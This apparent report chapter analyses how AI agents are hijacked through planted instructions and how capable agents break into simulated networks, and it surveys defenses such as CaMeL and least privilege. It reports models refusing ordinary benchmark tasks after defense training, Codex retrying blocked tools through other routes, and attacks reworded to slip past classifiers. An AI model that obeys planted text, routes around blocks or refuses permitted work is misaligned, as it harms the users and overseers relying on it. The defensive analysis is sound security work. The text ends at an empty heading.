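An outside agent must cross a boundary by exploiting a flaw, logging in, moving to another machine or raising its privileges. *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, by the security company Huntress, describes AI-assisted attacks as faster and noisier, but says they still set off the same detections. In one case, an intruder guessed the login for a remote-access account, then ran a script to collect more credentials. If the agent arrives with a stolen credential, the first crossing looks like an ordinary login, and the defender has to catch a later crossing or lure the agent to a decoy.

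### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a month and outsiders hijack 20 of those tasks. A detector catches 75% of the hijackings and wrongly flags 1.3% of the honest tasks. The task numbers are invented, but the error rates match those of one of the best methods for finding masqueraders in records of typed commands in Ben Salem and colleagues' survey.

| | Hijacked tasks | Honest tasks | Total |
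|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 1,300 | 1,315 |
| No alert | 5 | 98,680 | 98,685 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Only 15 of the 1,315 alerts, about one in 88, are real. In general, if *h* is the share of tasks that outsiders hijack, *d* the share of hijackings the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)). When *h* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false alerts than real ones.

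A detector that caught all 20 hijackings would barely help, because still only 20 of its 1,320 alerts (1.5%) would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because the company would then get about 115 alerts, 13% of them real.

Evidence about what the agent read could have a similar effect. Suppose every real alert came after the agent read outside text, but only a tenth of the false ones did. Analysts who started with those alerts would have 145 to check, and about 10% would be real.

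The methods in the survey's comparison had false-alarm rates between 1.3% and 7.7% and missed between 24% and 66% of the simulated masqueraders. Actual error rates could be much worse, because researchers made the test data by inserting one user's commands into another's record, so no real attacker was trying to avoid notice.

False alarms about people can ruin reputations, and Ben Salem and colleagues treat this as a serious constraint on detection. Pausing an innocent agent does less harm, so a company can act on weaker evidence. But 1,300 needless interruptions a month would be disruptive, and staff might well start to ignore the alerts.

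### A coding agent that looked like an intruder

Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a real case of this confusion. In March 2026 a developer was using OpenAI's Codex to build two web applications and complained to it about a loud computer fan. Unknown to the developer, an intruder had installed a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Codex suggested limiting the processor, which quieted the fan but left the miner running.

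A few hours later the developer installed Huntress's monitoring software, which soon raised alerts about both real intruders and Codex. One alert was for a Codex command that checked whether the developer's application was responding. An intruder might run a similar check to see what services a machine offers. The command also packed several operations into one line and hid some of its output, as attackers often do. Huntress did not consider the alert a mistake, because the rule had matched the pattern it was written to detect.

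To separate the two, the analysts matched the alerts against Codex's session logs and the developer's chat history. They also found at least two groups of attackers on the machine. One had copied 15 kinds of sensitive data, including cloud credentials, and an attacker later deleted more than 40 log files. Huntress says the record of what the developer had asked Codex to do was essential to the investigation.

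Codex made things harder by trying to clean up the machine itself. It stopped one miner, but it lacked full administrator access and probably couldn't see some of the attackers' hiding places. While it worked, another attacker was installing new ways to get back in. Huntress sells investigations by human analysts, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI can't replace them, but its account of the mixed-up alerts is detailed and convincing.

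A week of data from Windows machines in June 2026 shows that the problem isn't confined to one developer. In Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), Codex tried to download a genuine Python installer. When security software blocked the tool Codex was using, Codex tried variations and then a different tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that this kind of persistence used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script.

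Rules against credential theft accounted for 56% of the blocks on agents' activity, measured by the number of machines affected. One common cause was an agent decrypting stored browser data to operate a website. Sophos gives percentages without totals, so its data can't supply a false-alarm rate for the example above.

A company could silence these alerts by exempting its coding agents, but the exemption would also cover any that had been hijacked. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules and keeping others, because some actions are risky no matter who performs them. Elastic suggests that analysts also look at where a coding agent's commands connect and how they are written, since the raw alert looks much like an attack.

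### Responding to each case

| | The company's hijacked agent | An attacker's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Suspend the agent and any copies exposed to the same text | Block its connections and isolate the machines it reached |
| Revoke access | Cancel every credential the agent held | Cancel every credential the intruder used or could have copied |
| Investigate | Find what the agent read and replay the task | Trace how the intruder got in and where it went |
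| Repair | Remove the planted text, clear the agent's memory and reduce its access | Close the way in and remove anything that would let the intruder return |

To replay a task, the company gives the recorded inputs to an isolated copy of the agent whose tools have no real effect. It then removes the suspicious email and runs the task again. If the agent forwards the password resets only when the email is present, the email is probably the cause. A model's behavior varies from run to run, so one replay isn't enough. The method also needs a complete record, so it works poorly if the harness logs the agent's actions but not what it read.

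With an intruder, closing the way in matters more than cleaning up. In the Huntress case, the same attacker returned on April 16 after the developer's machine had been rebuilt. Huntress thinks the attacker used a known, unfixed flaw in one of the developer's applications. Huntress doesn't say that these attackers used agents, but an unfixed flaw would let an agent back in just as easily.

Often the company won't know at first which case it has, so a sensible start is to suspend the agent and cancel its credentials. If the company only suspends the agent, an outsider with a copy of its token can keep using it, and if the company only replaces the token, the planted text may hijack the agent again.

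### Finding out who was responsible

When an agent works through an employee's account, the logs show the employee's name. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security professionals, calls the result an "attribution gap" and traces it to agents that lack distinct identities. The employee could be blamed for something an outsider made the agent do. Tracing actions to people was difficult even before agents. ELICIT's developers initially couldn't identify the user behind 83% of the network events they recorded, and 28.6% remained unmatched after further work.

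Giving each agent a separate identity lets a company see which agent acted, but not who wrote the text that misled it. To find the author, the company has to trace the text to its source, which may be a forged email or an anonymous account. Forever Security had the malicious file from its customer's Downloads folder but couldn't establish how it got there.

When an attacker's own agent breaks in, the victim can usually work out from its logs what the agent did, but it lacks most of the evidence about who directed the agent. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell from its own records which model had broken in. To find out who was running the agent, a victim may need help from the model's developer or a hosting company.

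## What red-team tests measure

Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their tests can show how often an attack works, at least under controlled conditions. Incident reports rarely record how many attempts failed, so they can't show this. Red-teamers run two main kinds of test on AI agents.

In a hijacking test, red teams give a benign agent an ordinary task, plant instructions in something it will read, and count how often it carries out those instructions. In an intrusion test, they connect an agent to a simulated network, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets and what the attempt costs.

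### How a hijacking test works

To test a mail assistant, researchers could fill a mock mailbox with ordinary messages and add one that asks the assistant to forward a contract to an outside address. They would then ask the assistant to summarize the day's mail and check whether it forwarded the contract. If it did so in 30 of 1,000 trials, the *attack success rate* would be 3%.

Testers should also check that the assistant still writes a decent summary, because an assistant that refused every request would bring the attack success rate to 0% but be useless.

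The success rate of attacks depends on the whole setup, including the agent's tools and the attacker's skill, and not just on the model. VentureBeat gives an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests and risks.) In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated programs through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

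Even a perfect score has a margin of error. If the attack's true success rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time.

### Results for recent models

In August 2026 OpenAI updated its figures for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material the agent processed succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates were 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, two related models.

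The same update gives a far lower rate, about 0.05%, for "direct" attacks on Sol, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak. The 3.77% rate is therefore more relevant to a company worried about attacks through a stranger's email.

Anthropic's results also improved during 2026. In a review of the system card for Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the text in response to what the agent does.

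Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests.

The evidence for Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against the Gemini 4 Carbon model. If so, a model can resist every attack in other public tests and still have weaknesses that another test would reveal.

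Hijacking tests are now a regular part of model releases. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a section on prompt injection in agents, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes in its review. The rates for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 are a few months older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and may not apply to either of the newer models.

### How attempts add up

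An attacker can usually try more than once, so a low success rate can still mean a high risk. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table applies this formula to the 1% rate and three others, including 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.8% for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface.

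| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% |
| 17.8% | 86% | Nearly 100% |

If each attempt has a small probability *p* of succeeding, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* attempts for an even chance of success, or about 69 attempts at 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Reducing *p* tenfold therefore means the attacker must send ten times as many messages, which may cost very little if another program writes them.

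The formula also shows why a published rate needs an exact definition. The Fable 5 test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the same attacker would almost always fail.

### When attempts are not independent

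Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate an attacker's chance of success. For Opus 4.6, with a 17.8% chance per attempt, it predicts that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

A likely reason is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula predicts a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts. But the attacker would succeed in only about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 43% overall. Whenever scenarios differ in this way, using the average rate makes the formula's prediction too high.

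A similar pattern may explain Mythos Preview's results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan ran across 19 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's system card, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and describes the rate as still near zero after 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been about 10%.

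Repeating the same message raises an attacker's chance of success less than trying new ones, because a message that fails once against a model will probably fail again. Similarly, if an attacker sends one message to 100 companies that use the same agent, most of the attempts will succeed or fail together. The attacker is therefore more likely to get nothing than the formula suggests, but a success could affect many companies at once.

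If an attacker gets feedback and improves the text after each failure, each try is more likely to succeed than the last.

Defenders can also respond between attempts. A company that notices the fifth suspicious email can block the sender or suspend the agent before the attacker can send more. A hijacking test that allows 200 attempts at no risk to the attacker therefore represents a company that isn't monitoring for attacks.

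### Why fixed tests understate the risk

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. But the attacks become less informative once they are public, because developers can train models to resist them. A model may then learn to recognize those particular wordings without getting better at distinguishing data from instructions.

A fixed benchmark measures how an agent handles the attacks that someone thought to include. A determined attacker looks for the best attack against that particular agent. If the attacker also knows the benchmark and has as many tries, their best attack is at least as good as the best one in the benchmark, so the true risk from such an attacker can be much higher than the benchmark suggests, but not lower.

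In a January 2025 exercise by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, existing attacks hijacked an agent 11% of the time, while stronger attacks written for the exercise succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had seen only the first result would have greatly underestimated how easily its agent could be hijacked.

Public competitions are another way to find new attacks, because many people try to break the same agents. In the 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition, participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3.3%) succeeded.

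The percentage of attempts that succeed is hard to interpret because it combines experts with beginners and includes the failed attempts that led up to each working attack. It would fall if participants spent more time on difficult targets, even if the agents were just as vulnerable. The number of successes is more informative, since it shows that people with time and an incentive could find many working attacks.

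Competitions and adaptive tests can overstate the risk in other respects. Participants know that the agent will read their text, and they can often see what the agent does, but a real attacker often has neither advantage.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and advises readers to consider signs that the model recognized the evaluation. The warning is about alignment tests, but it would also apply to prompt-injection tests if a model were more suspicious of strange emails in an obviously artificial mailbox.

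### How an intrusion test works

Intrusion tests usually take place on a *cyber range*, a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses. Researchers give an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it take as many steps as it needs. They can record whether it reached the goal, how many steps it completed, and how much time and money it used.

The test measures what the agent can do, so researchers often turn off the safeguards that would make a public model refuse. In one comparison of seven models over 122 runs, AISI also gave the agents internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it.

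Red-team tests usually leave out an important part of a real attack, which is getting into the target's network. AISI says its ranges begin "at the point of initial network access", so they don't test whether an agent could have got that far by itself. Tricking an employee into revealing a password, for example, would normally happen before the point where the test starts. Getting in is often the hard part, since GTG-1002's agents failed to get into most of their roughly 30 targets.

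### AISI's hardest network

On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult range, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The designers did not deliberately plant a way into the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use an attack path the designers did not put there.

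*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which the company split its accounts and permissions into three separate systems, for corporate work, management, and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on the machines, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The agent started on a machine with network access but had no login for any of the three systems. To succeed, it had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research system, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

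The models received this goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior on its earlier ranges.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

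EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of such a result. But all the runs were on the same network, so they show much less about how the models would do on a different one.

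### Conditions that helped or hindered the models

Several conditions made the task easier than a real break-in. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not expect the models to comply as readily. The network had automatic security software but no people or AI systems to investigate alerts, which gave the agent many hours to experiment undisturbed. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

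A mistake in the test's router configuration gave the models a further advantage by letting them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They used this to reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The result therefore shows what the models could do once they were past the outer layer, but not that they could have got through it.

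Other conditions may have made the task harder. The network was small and had no real users, so the models had nobody to deceive and no departed employee's forgotten account to exploit. It also had none of the old, badly maintained systems that many companies still run. Zorz reports that AISI believes better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the models' results.

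The lack of cloud services could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack than most organizations, which rely on outside providers to manage identities. Zero Energy ran everything on its own machines. A cloud provider may be better at detecting an intruder, but a stolen cloud token can also give access to a lot at once, as one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate found.

The missing safeguards matter little to an attacker with an open-weight model, although such models are less capable than the best closed ones. They also matter less to attackers with approved access to a less restricted version of a model. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but that Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

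### Earlier results

Models improved very quickly on these ranges in 2026. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The article adds that AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates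 an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

By December, two models were succeeding every time on a network AISI had designed to be much harder. The comparison shows rapid progress but isn't a clean measure of its rate, because both the models and the ranges changed. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for models from other companies.

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also looks sharper on Zero Energy than elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared the same two models on several sets of tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which covers complete attacks that require planning and recovery from errors, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, success on the hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in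 the top category, "Elite".

When an attack has many steps, a moderate improvement in an agent's chance of completing each step can greatly raise its chance of completing the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 required steps and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. It would finish the whole attack less than 0.1% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, its chance per step would be 96%, and it would finish 27% of the time. With up to three tries per step, it would finish 77% of the time.

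These numbers are invented, and real steps are neither equally hard nor independent. But they show why persistence matters so much in an intrusion, and why a model can go from complete failure to regular success within one generation. It also helps to look at the number of completed steps alongside the final result, because a model that reliably stops at step 30 would score zero but might need only a small improvement to succeed.

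### Why the two sets of numbers cannot be ranked

GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed planted instructions in 3.77% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in 100% of runs. These rates don't show that attackers' own agents are the greater danger, because they measure different things. A hijacking test starts with an agent that already has access and measures whether it will obey an outsider, while an intrusion test measures whether an obedient agent can gain access.

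The two kinds of test also differ in what counts as an attempt. In a hijacking test, it may be a single email, which costs almost nothing to send, while a run on Zero Energy typically took 15 hours and cost $168. An attacker could send a great many emails for $168, so comparing the tests per dollar would give quite different results from comparing them per attempt.

The outcomes also differ. A successful hijacking can result in anything from a misleading summary to a stolen database, depending on what the agent can access. Success on Zero Energy always meant control of the research system, but AISI did not ask the models to steal or destroy anything once they had control.

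Other figures from the same sources would reverse the ranking and make hijacking look like the greater danger. Attacks on Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy.

To estimate the risk of a hijacking, a company would have to multiply the probabilities that an attacker's text reaches the agent, that the agent obeys it, and that the agent has enough access to do harm. Hijacking tests mainly estimate the probability that the agent obeys. To estimate the risk of an intrusion, the company would need the probabilities that an attacker has a capable and willing agent, that this agent gains a foothold, and that it reaches its goal before anyone stops it. AISI's test started with a willing agent that already had a foothold, and nobody was there to stop the agent.

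The unmeasured probabilities can easily matter more than the measured ones. If an attacker's agent always succeeds after gaining a foothold but gains a foothold at only one company in 50, it would succeed at 2% of companies. That is below 3.77%, though the 3.77% would also shrink once the company allowed for planted messages that never reach the agent and for agents that have nothing worth stealing.

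A better model can also be both harder to hijack and more capable of carrying out attacks. Mythos Preview had the lowest hijacking rates of the models compared on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. A company that deploys such a model gets an agent that is harder to hijack, but the company has no influence over which model an attacker uses.

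## Defenses against hijacking

Some defenses try to stop the model from obeying planted instructions. Others assume that it will sometimes obey and limit what the agent can then do. The most ambitious design of the second kind, CaMeL, locks in the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside content. Even the best recent models follow some planted instructions, so a company that gives an agent real authority needs both kinds of defense.

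### Making the model resist

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions so that the models learn to ignore them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some also teach an *instruction hierarchy*, which sets out how the model should behave when its system prompt conflicts with instructions from users or outside documents. Other defenses leave the model unchanged. A classifier can screen incoming text, or the harness can mark outside text to show the model where it came from. Google combines several of these methods. According to Gavish, the company collects new attacks, generates variants of them, and uses the results to retrain both its detectors and Gemini.

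In the mail assistant's case, a classifier might remove the stranger's request before the model sees it, or the model might read the request but keep summarizing. Either would be ideal for the employee, who would lose no features. The attacker's obvious response is to reword the email.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rewording helps attackers. It builds on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems where an attacker controls some of the content. A second model rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, with no feedback except whether earlier versions had worked. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, rewriting raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%.

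GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same classifier, only 4.6% of the rewritten attacks succeeded, so the model provided much of the protection.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left the choice of action to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A planted instruction can then pass as another item on the list. An employee who tells the mail assistant to "deal with whatever came in" therefore takes a bigger risk than one who asks for a summary.

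Filters also remove harmless text that agents need. As a result, PIGuard and a similar product, ProtectAI, cut the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

Defense training can do more damage than that. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested small open-weight models that had gone through two published kinds of defense training. The trained models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, before they had read any outside text, compared with about 3% for the untrained models. Some trained models refused to use their tools, and others wrote commands that the harness couldn't read. The harness kept retrying, so one trained version of Mistral-7B ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, compared with about half for the original. On a separate set of difficult attacks, the trained Llama-3 models refused fewer attacks than the untrained one.

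This damage isn't inevitable. A model that Meta trained with a related method ran out of steps on 14.4% of tasks, compared with 13.4% for a slightly older model without that training. Gavish reports that hardening Gemini has not made it less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures.

Large models can be overcautious too. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. They suspect the model associated the benchmark with attacks. They also report that Fable 5 completed 69% of those tasks when it ran without extra defenses, so the refusals can't all come from those runs.

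### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, ideally only for as long as the task lasts. For an agent that summarizes the morning's mail, the harness could request a token that permits only reading new messages and expires after ten minutes. The mail server would then reject any request to forward or delete messages, regardless of the model's output.

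The attacker could still insert a false statement into the summary, or leak data through an image or link if the harness displays those. The protection also weakens when the task requires more permissions. If the employee asks the assistant to answer the mail, the token has to permit sending, and the server can't distinguish a reply the employee wanted from one the attacker wanted.

Some developers let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, or offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these restrictions work poorly for recurring tasks. An assistant that updates a calendar from the inbox every day needs the same access every day, and having to grant it each morning may make the assistant less useful.

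Few organizations have replaced standing access, meaning permissions that stay active whether or not anyone is using them. In a January 2026 survey cited in an O'Reilly article, the security company CyberArk asked 500 US security practitioners about powerful accounts in general. Only 1% had fully implemented "just-in-time" access, which grants permissions when someone needs them and then withdraws them, and 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

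A 2026 report by Delinea, another security company, covers agents more directly. It found that 34% of organizations used long-lived credentials and 16% used just-in-time authorization. Some 74% said agents and other non-human accounts needed standing access to keep services running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. Both companies sell access-management products, so they benefit from alarming figures. "Fully implemented" is also a strict test. But even Delinea's 16% is a small minority. The stated reasons are believable, since a credential that expires at the wrong moment can stop a service customers rely on.

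### A separate identity for each agent

If the mail assistant logs in as the employee, the mail server has to treat the two alike. Giving the assistant its own identity, linked to the employee's, lets the server apply stricter rules to it. For example, the server could let the employee open password-reset messages but hide them from the assistant. The company could also cancel the assistant's token without locking the employee out.

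OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify who an agent is acting for. This is difficult with current software because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the common login standards assume predictable programs and a single identity behind each request.

An attacker who hijacks the assistant can still do everything the assistant's identity permits. A separate identity allows tighter limits, but someone has to set them.

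A company also has to know an agent exists before giving it an identity. O'Reilly cites one survey in which 75% of security chiefs had found unapproved AI tools running in their production systems, and another in which 76% of organizations did not fully govern or monitor their non-human identities.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the lethal trifecta beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

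- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments, because the last property includes changing things. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

Meta works through an email assistant much like the one here, and each way of following the rule leaves the attacker something to try:

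| What the assistant gives up | How it works | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Write from a trusted sender's stolen account |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no real mail | Use it to send spam |
| Acting freely | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Distort the summary, or write a draft that the person approves |

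The test environment is safe but doesn't help someone with a full inbox. Reading email only from trusted senders is more practical, though a salesperson whose customers are all strangers would lose most of the benefit. The last option, in which a person approves the drafts, keeps the most useful features, and its security depends on that person.

An agent can switch between combinations during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. A company that follows the rule also has to treat the agent's memory as untrusted input, unless the company knows where every entry came from.

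### Egress control

Egress control limits where an agent may send data. For the mail assistant, this could mean a list of permitted recipients, a block on loading images from the web, and a ban on opening web addresses that the model has composed itself, since these can contain stolen data. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that stop agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already publicly indexed, which blocks addresses an attacker creates for a single theft. Google also restricts which tools an agent can use in succession. Gavish explains that Google can change such rules through a central settings system, which is faster than retraining a model when a new attack appears.

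With these limits in place, the stranger would not receive the password-reset messages. The assistant could still delete the originals, because deletion sends nothing out.

A permitted destination can also be public. O'Reilly describes an attack called GitLost, in which the security company Noma got an agent on GitHub to copy a private project's contents into a public comment. The data never left GitHub, so a list of approved sites would not have helped. The malicious Nx packages similarly uploaded secrets to the victims' own accounts. An egress rule has to account for who can read the destination as well as where it is.

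### Human confirmation

A harness can pause before any consequential action and ask a person to approve it. If the mail assistant displayed a request to forward eleven password-reset messages to an unknown address, most employees would refuse.

Human approval can stop a hijacked agent only if the person reads the request. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that experts have such lapses too, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fake email while jet-lagged.

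One remedy is for the agent to ask the user for approval less often. Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest three levels of approval in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The agent could read non-sensitive data without asking. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files if the details came from an untrusted source, and strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. They did not test the scheme on an agent, but it would spare the user most of the questions about harmless actions.

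The request also has to show what will actually happen. O'Reilly reports that Adversa AI, a security company, got past the safety checks in 10 of 11 open-source coding agents. The checks read each command as the agent wrote it, but the command shell rewrote it before running it. A person who saw the same text would have missed the change too. For the mail assistant, the harness should build the request from the actual recipient and attachments, because a hijacked model might describe them misleadingly.

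Requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions works worst against plausible requests. An attacker could pose as a supplier and ask for last month's invoice, and an employee who sees a routine reply to a supplier has little reason to object.

### Instruction files, plugins and memory

The controls above mostly deal with what an agent does during a task. Instruction files, plugins and memory can affect every task that follows, so a company should review them before an agent uses them.

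According to O'Reilly, the security company Wiz found that Amazon Q Developer would automatically load and run tool settings from any folder a developer opened. In some setups, this gave an agent the developer's full access to Amazon's cloud. A company can turn off automatic loading where the product allows it, and have a second person review changes to instruction files, as they would changes to code.

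Some developers offer directories of vetted plugins, and a company can test other plugins in a sandbox before giving them access to real data. *Taming OpenClaw* cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of tools from community contributors. Most users can't perform such an audit. Each update also has to be checked, because a tool that passes can change in its next version, as Amazon Q did when its release process picked up an attacker's code.

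The mail assistant could label each memory with its source and ignore those that came from strangers' emails. An attacker could then no longer plant a memory that takes effect weeks later, but could still try to hijack the task in progress with a new email.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind researchers introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, so that the model that makes decisions never reads anything a stranger wrote.

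In Willison's example, an employee asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email but doesn't show it to the privileged model.
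3. A *quarantined* model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything the email tells it to do.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from the email. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tags record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can block the message or ask the employee.

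Willison's original proposal had the two models but no tags. Planted text could not add a step to the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy check is meant to catch that substitution.

When the employee asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan contains no step that forwards or deletes anything. The stranger's email can't add such a step, however persuasive it is, but it can still corrupt the summary. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the text it shows the user, so a planted request to forward a file could look like advice to the employee, who might follow it.

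### CaMeL's results and costs

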